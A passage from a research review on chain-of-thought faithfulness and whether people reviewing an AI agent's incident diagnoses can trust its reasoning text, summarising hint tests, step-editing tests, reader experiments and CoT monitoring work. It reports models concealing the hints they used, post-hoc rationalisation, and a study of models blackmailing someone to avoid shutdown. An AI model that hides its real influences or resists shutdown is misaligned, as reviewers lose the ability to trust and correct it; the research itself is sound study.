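| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | +23.3 |
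| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |

The two methods rank the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other. Much of the gap comes from a hint that a Stanford professor favours the wrong option. Claude judged that the text acknowledged this hint in 53.9% of cases, compared with 97.3% by the other method. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the argument relied on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 74.8% is also nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates are best read as rough comparisons within one study.

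Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a claim that someone had broken into the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The hints they acknowledged least often are the kind an incident ticket is likely to contain, such as a senior colleague's guess or the agent's own diagnosis from last week.

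Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a cruder keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer may omit the hint just because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a reviewer who gets a justification instead of the reasoning text probably won't learn about the colleague's guess.

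### What silence about a hint means

The hint test covers only the runs in which the model followed the hint. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek and colleagues found that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases despite a misleading hint. Many of them did not mention the hint in those cases either, though it is debatable whether a model should have to report a hint it ignored. Newer models may follow hints less often. A LessWrong post, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than its predecessors, which made the tests less informative. The post disputes how much less informative they have become.

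Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. A text that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. They tested three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with no mention of the hint. Then they had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k reasoning texts would mention it:

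faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over questions

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option.

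Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. Incompleteness is still a problem for someone reviewing an incident, who usually reads only one text. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, that reviewer would usually find no mention of it, even though 16 texts would include at least one mention 89% of the time. Barez and colleagues' definition also counts leaving out a critical factor as unfaithful, so the two papers differ more over what to call an omission than over what models do.

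A reviewer would have trouble finding comparable rates for commercial models in the developers' own reports. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some tests, but these measure different things. Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

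### Editing the steps

The other main test changes the reasoning text but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same however the steps are changed, the model probably did not need them. According to Young's summary, the answer's dependence on the text varied substantially between tasks.

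Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show the logic of the test on very small models that they trained themselves. Each problem has one intermediate step, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. For example:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 is −1, which equals 96 modulo 97. If we replace the 18 with a random number, such as 50, a model that works step by step will calculate 50 − 19 and answer 31. A model that ignores the intermediate step and works from the original expression will still answer 96. Without the replacement, both models can write the same correct line, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text.

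Wang and colleagues corrupted some of the intermediate steps in the models' training data. Below a certain level of corruption, the models used the intermediate step, apparently because one operation is easier to learn than two. Above that level, they increasingly ignored it.

The results are harder to interpret with larger models. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning texts that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. So the text was affecting those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. But a changed answer doesn't show that the model used the text as a reader would expect.

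An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. The model may have noticed the planted mistake and worked around it, or the altered step may have been minor. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with human labels on individual reasoning texts. Each test received an F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful texts it finds with the share of the texts it flags that are in fact unfaithful. The test that adds mistakes scored 66.7 out of 100 on algebra problems for Llama 3.1 8B, but 15.4 on biology questions for GPT-4o-mini. Random guessing scored about 37 on both. An organisation would therefore learn little from an unchanged answer when testing one disputed diagnosis, and it would need a model that lets users edit the reasoning and continue from there.

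Changing the evidence is more practical. A reviewer could delete an alert, run the agent again to see whether the diagnosis changes, and check whether the original reasoning mentioned that alert. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which removed objects from photographs shown to eight open models. Reasoning written before the answer sometimes omitted an object whose removal had shifted the model's probabilities a lot, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer better reflected which objects had been influential, so reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful because the model wrote it before the answer.

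### Justifications and broken chains

Shen and colleagues divide unfaithful reasoning into two kinds. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has already reached an answer and writes the steps to justify it. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

Barez and colleagues give an example of each from other researchers' work. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and traced its internal activity. The model had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented the steps as if they led forwards to 4. In the second example, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have found 13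 in some way it did not write down.

Shen and colleagues built a dataset of over 1,000 reasoning texts from four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts labelled each text and discussed their disagreements. They classed 42% of the unfaithful texts as post-hoc and 58% as spurious chains. The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%).

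The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But they judged from the text alone, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness that way. The agreement shows that the two experts applied the same criteria, but not that those criteria match what happened inside the model. The automated method that came closest to the labels was having another language model read the text, which is unsurprising because the experts had also relied on the text. Separate experiments have tested whether ordinary readers can see which steps mattered.

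### Explanation or working notes?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning text alone does not explain its behaviour, and they worry that people treat it as if it did. Of 1,000 recent papers that had models write out their reasoning, 217 relied on the text as an account of the model's internal reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. GPT-4o classified the papers, so these counts are approximate.

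Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a different idea of what the text is. Imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed in order to carry on, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking in between. A language model is in a similar position. If S_k is the text so far and M is the model, each cycle gives

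S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means adding the new word or word fragment to the end. Only the text carries information from one cycle to the next.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is computed from all the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes 42 needs the earlier numbers, but someone who reads them does not learn the formula. Another program might add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. Similarly, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might have a function for the model other than its ordinary meaning.

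Levy and colleagues side with Kambhampati and colleagues, whose 2025 paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* also rejects reading this text as an explanation. Experiments in which models learn to answer correctly after irrelevant reasoning, as with the shark and the canned peas, give this view some support. But the whiteboard and Catalan number examples show what a model could do, not what current models usually do. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on huge amounts of human writing may incline models to use words in roughly their normal sense.

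METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts from much the same idea but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if it leaves some things out. If a model cannot do a task without working notes, the notes have to contain something about how the model did it. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so, according to METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025). In Zaman and Srivastava's summary, Korbak and colleagues (2025) also consider the text useful for spotting undesired behaviour but warn against relying on it alone. Barez and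 colleagues also want developers to keep using it for monitoring, so the practical disagreement is fairly narrow.

METR's result helps a reviewer more with some diagnoses than with others. A model probably needs written notes to match the timestamps of alerts from 60 components. But it can go from a single log line, "Unable to open device", to "hardware failure" without notes, and write the argument afterwards. The reasoning text is therefore least dependable for quick, familiar-looking diagnoses like the one in the mlx5_1 case. METR's monitor also had an easier job than a reviewer, because it was looking for one known behaviour rather than a wrong conclusion. Oversight may also become less effective as AI advances. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how monitoring and incident investigation could degrade.

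### Does a reviewer need faithful reasoning?

An answer can be right or wrong, and its reasoning text can be faithful or unfaithful, so there are four combinations. The diagnoses below are invented variations on the mlx5_1 case. In the second row, the ticket includes a colleague's guess.

| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The agent reads `NCCL_IB_HCA`, finds that it includes the Ethernet card, and concludes that the setting is wrong. | The agent runs `ibv_devinfo`, which fails. It takes the failure as a sign of a dead card and concludes that the hardware is faulty. |
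| Unfaithful | A colleague has written "probably the NCCL settings". The agent adopts the guess, then gives the same argument about the setting and never mentions the colleague. | A colleague has written "bad card again?" The agent adopts the guess, then gives the same argument about `ibv_devinfo` and never mentions the colleague. |

The two reasoning texts in each column could be identical. An engineer deciding whether to accept the diagnosis doesn't need to know which row the text came from. If the setting does include the Ethernet card, the argument on the left holds, whether the agent found it by investigating or by looking for support for a colleague's hunch. If `ibv_devinfo` also fails on a healthy machine, the argument on the right doesn't hold in either row. Levy and colleagues call such a text a rationalisation, meaning a series of steps that lets a reader verify the answer.

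This works only to the extent that the argument is complete, and a diagnosis seldom rules out every other possible cause. For the causes it leaves open, the engineer relies on the agent having searched for evidence fairly. An agent that started from the colleague's guess may have fetched only evidence that supported it, and then the lack of contrary evidence in the trace means little. So faithfulness is of some use even to the engineer, mainly for deciding how much more to check.

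It would be more valuable if unfaithful reasoning were a reliable sign of a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues' labels suggest that it is a moderate one:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled faithful | 605 | 189 |
| Labelled unfaithful | 185 | 204 |

A reviewer who rejected every answer labeled unfaithful would catch 52% of the wrong answers and reject 23% of the correct ones. Of the answers the reviewer accepted, 24% would be wrong, compared with 33% if the reviewer accepted everything. But the experts assigned the labels by reading, and they may have mistaken bad arguments for unfaithful ones. Some of the association between unfaithful labels and wrong answers may also reflect which questions were hard, since 123 of the 204 texts that were both wrong and unfaithful came from biology questions and a test of common misconceptions.

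Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used a measure that depends less on how convincing the text is. First, a strong language model marks which earlier steps logically support each step and the final answer. Then the researchers calculate how much the tested model's predictions depend on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much they depend on other parts of the earlier reasoning (D₁):

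unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

To check the measure, the researchers gave models an answer, said that an expert endorsed it, and told them not to mention it. For Qwen3-30B on the MATH benchmark, this raised the final answer's unfaithfulness from 3.1% to 5.0%, a small change in the expected direction.

Liu and colleagues then compared right and wrong answers from five open models, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives Cliff's delta for Qwen3-30B. Delta is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the probability of the reverse. A delta of zero means no association between the score and whether the answer is right.

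| | Final answer | Whole reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.25 | −0.18 |

The associations are weak and change sign from one dataset to another, and the other models showed no consistent pattern either. Unfaithful final answers were, however, associated with greater uncertainty, measured by how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible words (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). None of these tasks is a diagnosis, and the measure of faithfulness would miss an outside influence that did not change how the steps depend on one another. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that a detector of unfaithful reasoning would also detect wrong diagnoses.

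The rows of the first table matter much more to the developer who has to stop the error from recurring. If the agent misread the failed command, a note that `ibv_devinfo` never works in these containers should fix the problem. If it was following the colleague's guess, the note only removes one justification, and the agent may well find another. The developer can find out which happened by rerunning the incident several times with the guess and several times without it.

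A model's explanations carry some information about what it will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in tests covering seven domains, an observer predicted frontier models' behaviour better with the models' own explanations than without them. This result is an average over many cases, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the explanation of a particular failure is true.

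The observer did better with the explanation on average across many cases, but a developer can't tell from that average whether the explanation of one particular failure is the true one.

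## Can readers follow the steps and find the faulty one?

A developer who wants to know why an agent went wrong has to see which steps in its reasoning text influenced later ones. People do this badly, at least as researchers have measured it. An engineer deciding whether to accept a diagnosis only has to find a step that is false or doesn't follow. People are good at finding planted errors in short texts, but they miss many of the errors that models make on their own.

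### Which step led to which

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can follow the steps. The participants were 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. The texts came from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school arithmetic problems. Both models solved every problem, so there was no error to find. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence.

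The researchers found the right answers by carrying out the removals. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the target again. A step s_c counts as influencing the target s_t if

M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1} without s_c) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1})

where q is the problem, M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". They never tested the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence simply writes it again. The model always took its most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause a change. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

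One question concerned James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Option | Sentence in the reasoning text | Target after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | Same meaning |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | Same meaning |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | "So first, maybe I should find ..." |
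| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | Same meaning |

The right answer is C, a sentence with no information about sprints. B looks like the obvious choice because the target repeats a fact from it, but the problem also gives the distance, so the model could write the target without B. Participants even saw the start of the replacement sentence as a hint.

Readers chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific background, more education, familiarity with reasoning texts and more time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

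People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. The second score is below chance, which suggests that something about the wrong options attracted people and that they weren't simply guessing.

Agreement between readers did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same option. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these popular choices as 42%, but the body gives 40%. The lower figure fits better, since 40% of 25 is 10 questions and 42% would be 10.5. Guessing would have got about six right.

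The most popular choice was sometimes right when the text was doing plain arithmetic. In one problem, most people saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led to the sentence dividing 16 by 4. They did worse on remarks about the reasoning itself. In a problem about the price of drinking glasses, they had to find the sentence that led to "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose one that worked out the discounted price, but the sentence that mattered was the opening one, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model stated the total instead of questioning its work.

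### What a deleted sentence can and can't show

Readers may understand more of a reasoning text than the 29% suggests, partly because the text can repeat itself. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may have no effect, even though the model needs one of them. In a question about sheep in three cities, for example, the target multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's number. Most people chose the sentence saying that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle. The test marked them wrong because deleting that sentence changed nothing, but the text repeated the fact just before the target, so the model still had it.

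This can affect the score because the wrong options were all sentences whose removal, one at a time, made no difference. A reader could therefore be marked wrong for picking a fact the model did use. But Levy and colleagues consider the test generous because participants had to find only one influence out of possibly many. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The test also measures influence on the next sentence, not on the answer. In the sprint example, "So first, maybe I should find ..." is a reasonable way to continue, and the model may well have reached the same total. A reader could therefore be right that C is unimportant to the solution but still misjudge its effect on the next sentence.

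In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address some of these problems. They remove a sentence and have the model continue from that point many times. If the same idea comes back later, they remove it again, and they count how many removals it takes to keep the idea out. Then they compare the final decisions in runs where the idea never returned with those in runs where it was present.

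They applied this to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. When they removed each sentence only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they removed each idea until it stopped reappearing, sentences that laid out plans clearly had more influence than the others. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no influence, and usually disappeared after one to four removals.

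So a better measurement changes which steps count as influential, but it doesn't make them easier to spot by reading. Readers would probably take the statement about survival for the motive. But Macar and colleagues didn't test readers, and nobody seems to have repeated the 50-question test using this measure of influence. Until someone does, the safest interpretation of the 29% is that people can't tell from the text which single sentence changed what the model wrote next.

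### Finding a planted error

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave readers a task closer to an engineer's. They tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects how well people find mistakes in it. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering, writing each solution in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. The error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

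Fifty people recruited in university classes took part. For each solution, they could name the faulty step, say there was no error, or answer "I cannot determine". The table gives counts of responses. "Flagged" includes "I cannot determine", while the fourth column covers only the faulty solutions for which the reader named a step.

| Format | What the reader sees | Faulty solutions flagged | Right step named | Correct solutions flagged | Voted most helpful |
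|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer, with no request for reasoning | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | One step after another | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | Sampled solutions, with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
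| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Readers flagged 92% to 96% of the faulty solutions in every format, but how often they named the right step varied widely between formats. With plain text, they named it in 21 of 24 faulty solutions (87.5%), compared with 12 of 24 (50%) with Plan-and-Solve. The 95.5% figure for plain text is higher because it leaves out the two readers who missed the error.

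The gap in localisation between those two formats is unlikely to be chance, but the gap in false alarms is only three responses and could well be. Even the localisation gap may have more to do with the particular errors than with the format. The Plan-and-Solve errors came from just six problems, with about four readers each, so two or three awkwardly placed errors would lower the score a lot. Of the 12 people who found the right step in that format, none described the type of error as the researchers had labelled it, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. The errors planted in the plans may have been less clear-cut.

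Several features of the experiment made the readers' job easier than reviewing a real trace:

- The solutions averaged 3.79 steps, so even a random pick would name the right step about a quarter of the time.
- Each faulty solution had exactly one error, which the researchers had checked was possible to locate.
- Nearly half the solutions were faulty in most formats, and the question told people to look for an error. An engineer who sees one wrong diagnosis in ten has much less reason to be suspicious.
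- Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some correct and some faulty. After a few of them, a reader could notice an error by remembering how the other versions went.

The planted errors were also the easiest kind to catch, because something else on the page contradicted them, whereas spotting the mistake in the mlx5_1 trace took outside knowledge. So the 95.5% probably overstates how well people would do on real diagnoses, perhaps by a lot.

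### Why 29% and 95.5% can both be right

The sprint example shows how someone could fail the first test and pass the second. Suppose sentence B had given the distance as 50 metres. Anyone who compared it with the problem would see the mistake and pass a test like that of Lim and colleagues, without needing to know whether the model relied on B when it wrote the target. They could still fail the first test by choosing B, which was a wrong option because removing it from the original text made no measurable difference.

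A reader checks a step by comparing it with the problem, the earlier steps and whatever else they know, none of which requires access to the model. To say what the step caused, the reader has to predict what the model would have written without it, and the text doesn't show that.

Participants in the six-format study found nearly all the planted errors in plain step-by-step text, but they agreed little on which steps mattered in that format. On a separate problem, they had to pick the step most important for the final answer and the step that introduced an important supporting fact. For the plain text, their agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.30 on the most important step and 0.07 on the supporting one.

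Both findings fit Levy and colleagues' view in *State over Tokens* that readers can sometimes check reasoning text as an argument, even though the text doesn't explain the model's computation.

Repairing an agent requires both checking its reasoning and working out what caused its failure. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting reasoning, divides the work into judging whether the solution is correct, locating the error and explaining why it occurred. A reader can often do the first two by checking, but explaining an error or identifying which one was decisive requires an understanding of causes. A developer can find a false sentence by reading, but usually has to correct it and run the agent again to learn whether it caused the run to fail.

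### Errors that nobody planted

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested readers on mistakes a model made by itself. Eighty people recruited online each checked four of Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to school arithmetic problems, two right and two wrong. If they thought a solution was wrong, they wrote feedback and the model tried again.

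Of these people, 43 read ordinary step-by-step text. The other 37 read a version designed for users, which gave the goal, premises and result of every step. They could also click to see which earlier steps each step depended on.

| | Ordinary text | User-centred text |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |
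| Wrong solutions fixed by feedback, among those people | 60% | 36% |

The differences in judgement accuracy and successful feedback were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the new design made people worse, but it gives no sign that the design helped. The two groups also read solutions from different prompts, so they may have faced different mistakes.

More importantly, both groups missed many errors. Someone who accepted every solution would have judged 50% of them correctly, so 62% and 68% are not impressive. Schröppel doesn't give a detection rate, but the reported figures set limits on it. The ordinary group caught at most 48 of 86 wrong solutions, or 56%, assuming that all 24 people who recognised a wrong solution recognised both of theirs. It caught at least about 36%, the rate implied by its 68% accuracy if nobody rejected a right solution. The same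 reasoning gives a detection rate between 24% and 35% for the user-centred text.

Lim and colleagues' readers flagged more than nine in ten planted errors, partly on problems from the same collection of school arithmetic. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to planting. Still, Llama solves about 95% of these problems, so the ones it gets wrong are probably confusing ones, where a mistake looks reasonable to a person too. Inserting a wrong number into a good solution doesn't select for such mistakes.

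Reviewers find it especially difficult to agree on where an error is when the problems are harder. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to physics questions written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pilot, six annotators independently read 18 of the solutions and looked for the first false step. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They named the same step only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match.

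When two annotators name different steps as the first faulty one, at most one of them can be right. So if there was one right answer each time, the annotators found it at most 72% of the time on average. The true figure is probably lower, because reaching 72% would require every agreement to be correct and one annotator to be right in every disagreement. They were careful readers who had watched a training video and studied worked examples.

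Exploration, where a model tries an approach that doesn't work and then drops it, caused the most disagreement. Yeadon and colleagues decided not to count this as an error unless it included a false statement. A diagnosing agent that checks the database as a possible cause, rules it out and moves on has likewise not made a mistake, but a reader looking for the first wrong step may well mark it as one.

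One of the physics errors shows how hard such a mistake can be to notice. The language model had to work out how a violin model's parameters change when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in a group goes up or down. It correctly answered "down", but its argument was about an amplitude when the question concerned a frequency. To catch this, a reader has to keep track of what each symbol stands for, and a correct final answer gives the reader no reason to check.

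The main set of these solutions had a median of 10 to 12.5 steps, depending on the group, about three times as many as in the six-format study. Agent runs can be far longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used failed runs that averaged 156 steps, and pairs of annotators agreed on the step where the failure began 40.3% of the time. Length isn't the only factor, since Qi and colleagues got much better agreement on customer-service runs of about 29 steps.

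### Easy to read, or easy to check?

The evidence for choosing a format by asking reviewers which one they prefer is poor, though some of the reported contrasts between preference and performance are weaker than they sound. Lim and colleagues emphasise that Plan-and-Solve was the favourite, even though readers located errors in it much less well than in plain text. But it won by only 13 votes to 11, and when asked which format made it easiest to detect an incorrect step, 16 people chose plain text and six chose Plan-and-Solve. They may have liked Plan-and-Solve for other reasons, such as making it easier to see how the steps relate to each other, a question on which it got the most votes.

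Least-to-Most got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong, and readers located the error in 19 of 21 cases. It also had the highest false-alarm rate, although that was only five of 24 responses. Readers seem to have noticed that the format helped them find errors, but not that it might also lead them to see errors that weren't there.

In Schröppel's experiment, people rated the user-centred text as easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43), but they judged no more solutions correctly with it. One likely reason is that the user-centred solutions were about three times as long. Making each step self-contained means repeating information, and readers have to check every repetition. A design that makes individual steps easier to understand can therefore make the whole solution more work to review.

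Training methods may also make the raw reasoning text harder to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how useful different texts were for training and how easy people found them. They trained four small models on questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. Each model learned in turn from DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations generated by a program. R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases.

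People also found R1's reasoning the hardest to follow. Each type of text had 25 raters, who saw five examples. (The paper's abstract says there were 100 people in total, but its introduction says 125 in five groups.) Raters gave R1's reasoning 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's derivations. They also gave R1's text 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand, twice the score of the derivations.

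*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found a small effect in the same direction. Training a model only to answer correctly lowered the legibility of its reasoning by 2.1 points, while training it only for faithfulness raised legibility by 1.5. The legibility scores came from another language model, not from people.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use the raw text to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Those explanations would be more pleasant to read, but the study's raters never had to find an error, so it doesn't show that people find more errors in easier texts. A summary can be easier to follow because it leaves out evidence that a reviewer needs, as the short reports from OpenRCA's standard agent did.

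## Does seeing the reasoning help people reject wrong answers?

Many of the readers in those experiments knew they were looking for a mistake, whereas a reviewer at work has to decide whether to accept an answer. In the most direct comparison so far between people who saw the reasoning and people who saw only the answer, both groups rejected about 46% of the wrong answers. The people who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right answers, but the study was too small to settle whether reasoning affects either rate. Explanations written to defend an answer seem to make people more willing to accept it, whether it is right or wrong.

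### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from JEE Advanced, a hard engineering entrance exam in India. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument, but few could solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer.

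Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random. Participants earned $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgement, so accepting every answer would have earned only half the possible bonus.

Each person saw the answers in one of five forms:

- Answer only: the problem and R1's answer.
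- Reasoning text: everything R1 wrote before answering. R1 called no tools, so this was its whole trace.
- Summary: a version of the reasoning text that GPT-4o-mini had cut to under 250 words, similar to what commercial products show.
- Case for: a justification by another model, DeepSeek V3. It received the problem and the answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. It received the same instruction when the answer was wrong.
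- Case for and against: DeepSeek V3's reasons why the answer might be correct, followed by its reasons why it might be incorrect.

One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. In its reasoning text, R1 worked through the solution and checked whether a symmetry rule was always valid. In the two-sided version, the case against the answer listed mistakes a solver could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but R1 had made none of them. In this example at least, that version gave readers places to look for an error without any evidence that there was one.

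### What people accepted

The paper reports 25 people per group, although the percentages in the first and last rows of this table fit groups of 24. The gap is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, so someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would have a gap of zero.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
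|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Case for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. This fits an earlier paper they cite, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), which showed that explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether it was right or wrong.

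The table supports this conclusion for the one-sided justifications, since people accepted more right and wrong answers when they saw them, but not for the reasoning text. People who saw the reasoning text accepted more answers overall (64.5% against 57.3%), but the whole increase came from right answers. The share of wrong answers they rejected (the detection rate) stayed at 46%, while the share of right answers they rejected (the false-alarm rate) fell from 40% to 25%. If these figures are accurate, reading the reasoning helped people by making them less likely to reject right answers.

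Two other claims in the paper don't match its figures. In the introduction, Palod and colleagues write that reasoning texts and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but false trust was highest with no explanation. They also describe the two-sided version as the only one that reduced false trust below that baseline, but all four types of explanation did. They suggest that the baseline was high because participants with little knowledge could not judge an answer without an explanation. This is plausible, but it would mean that the explanations helped.

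It is unclear why the reasoning text would raise acceptance of right answers but not wrong ones. Perhaps any long, careful-looking argument is persuasive, but the arguments for wrong answers had enough visible flaws to cancel the effect. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from chance.

### What 25 people per group can show

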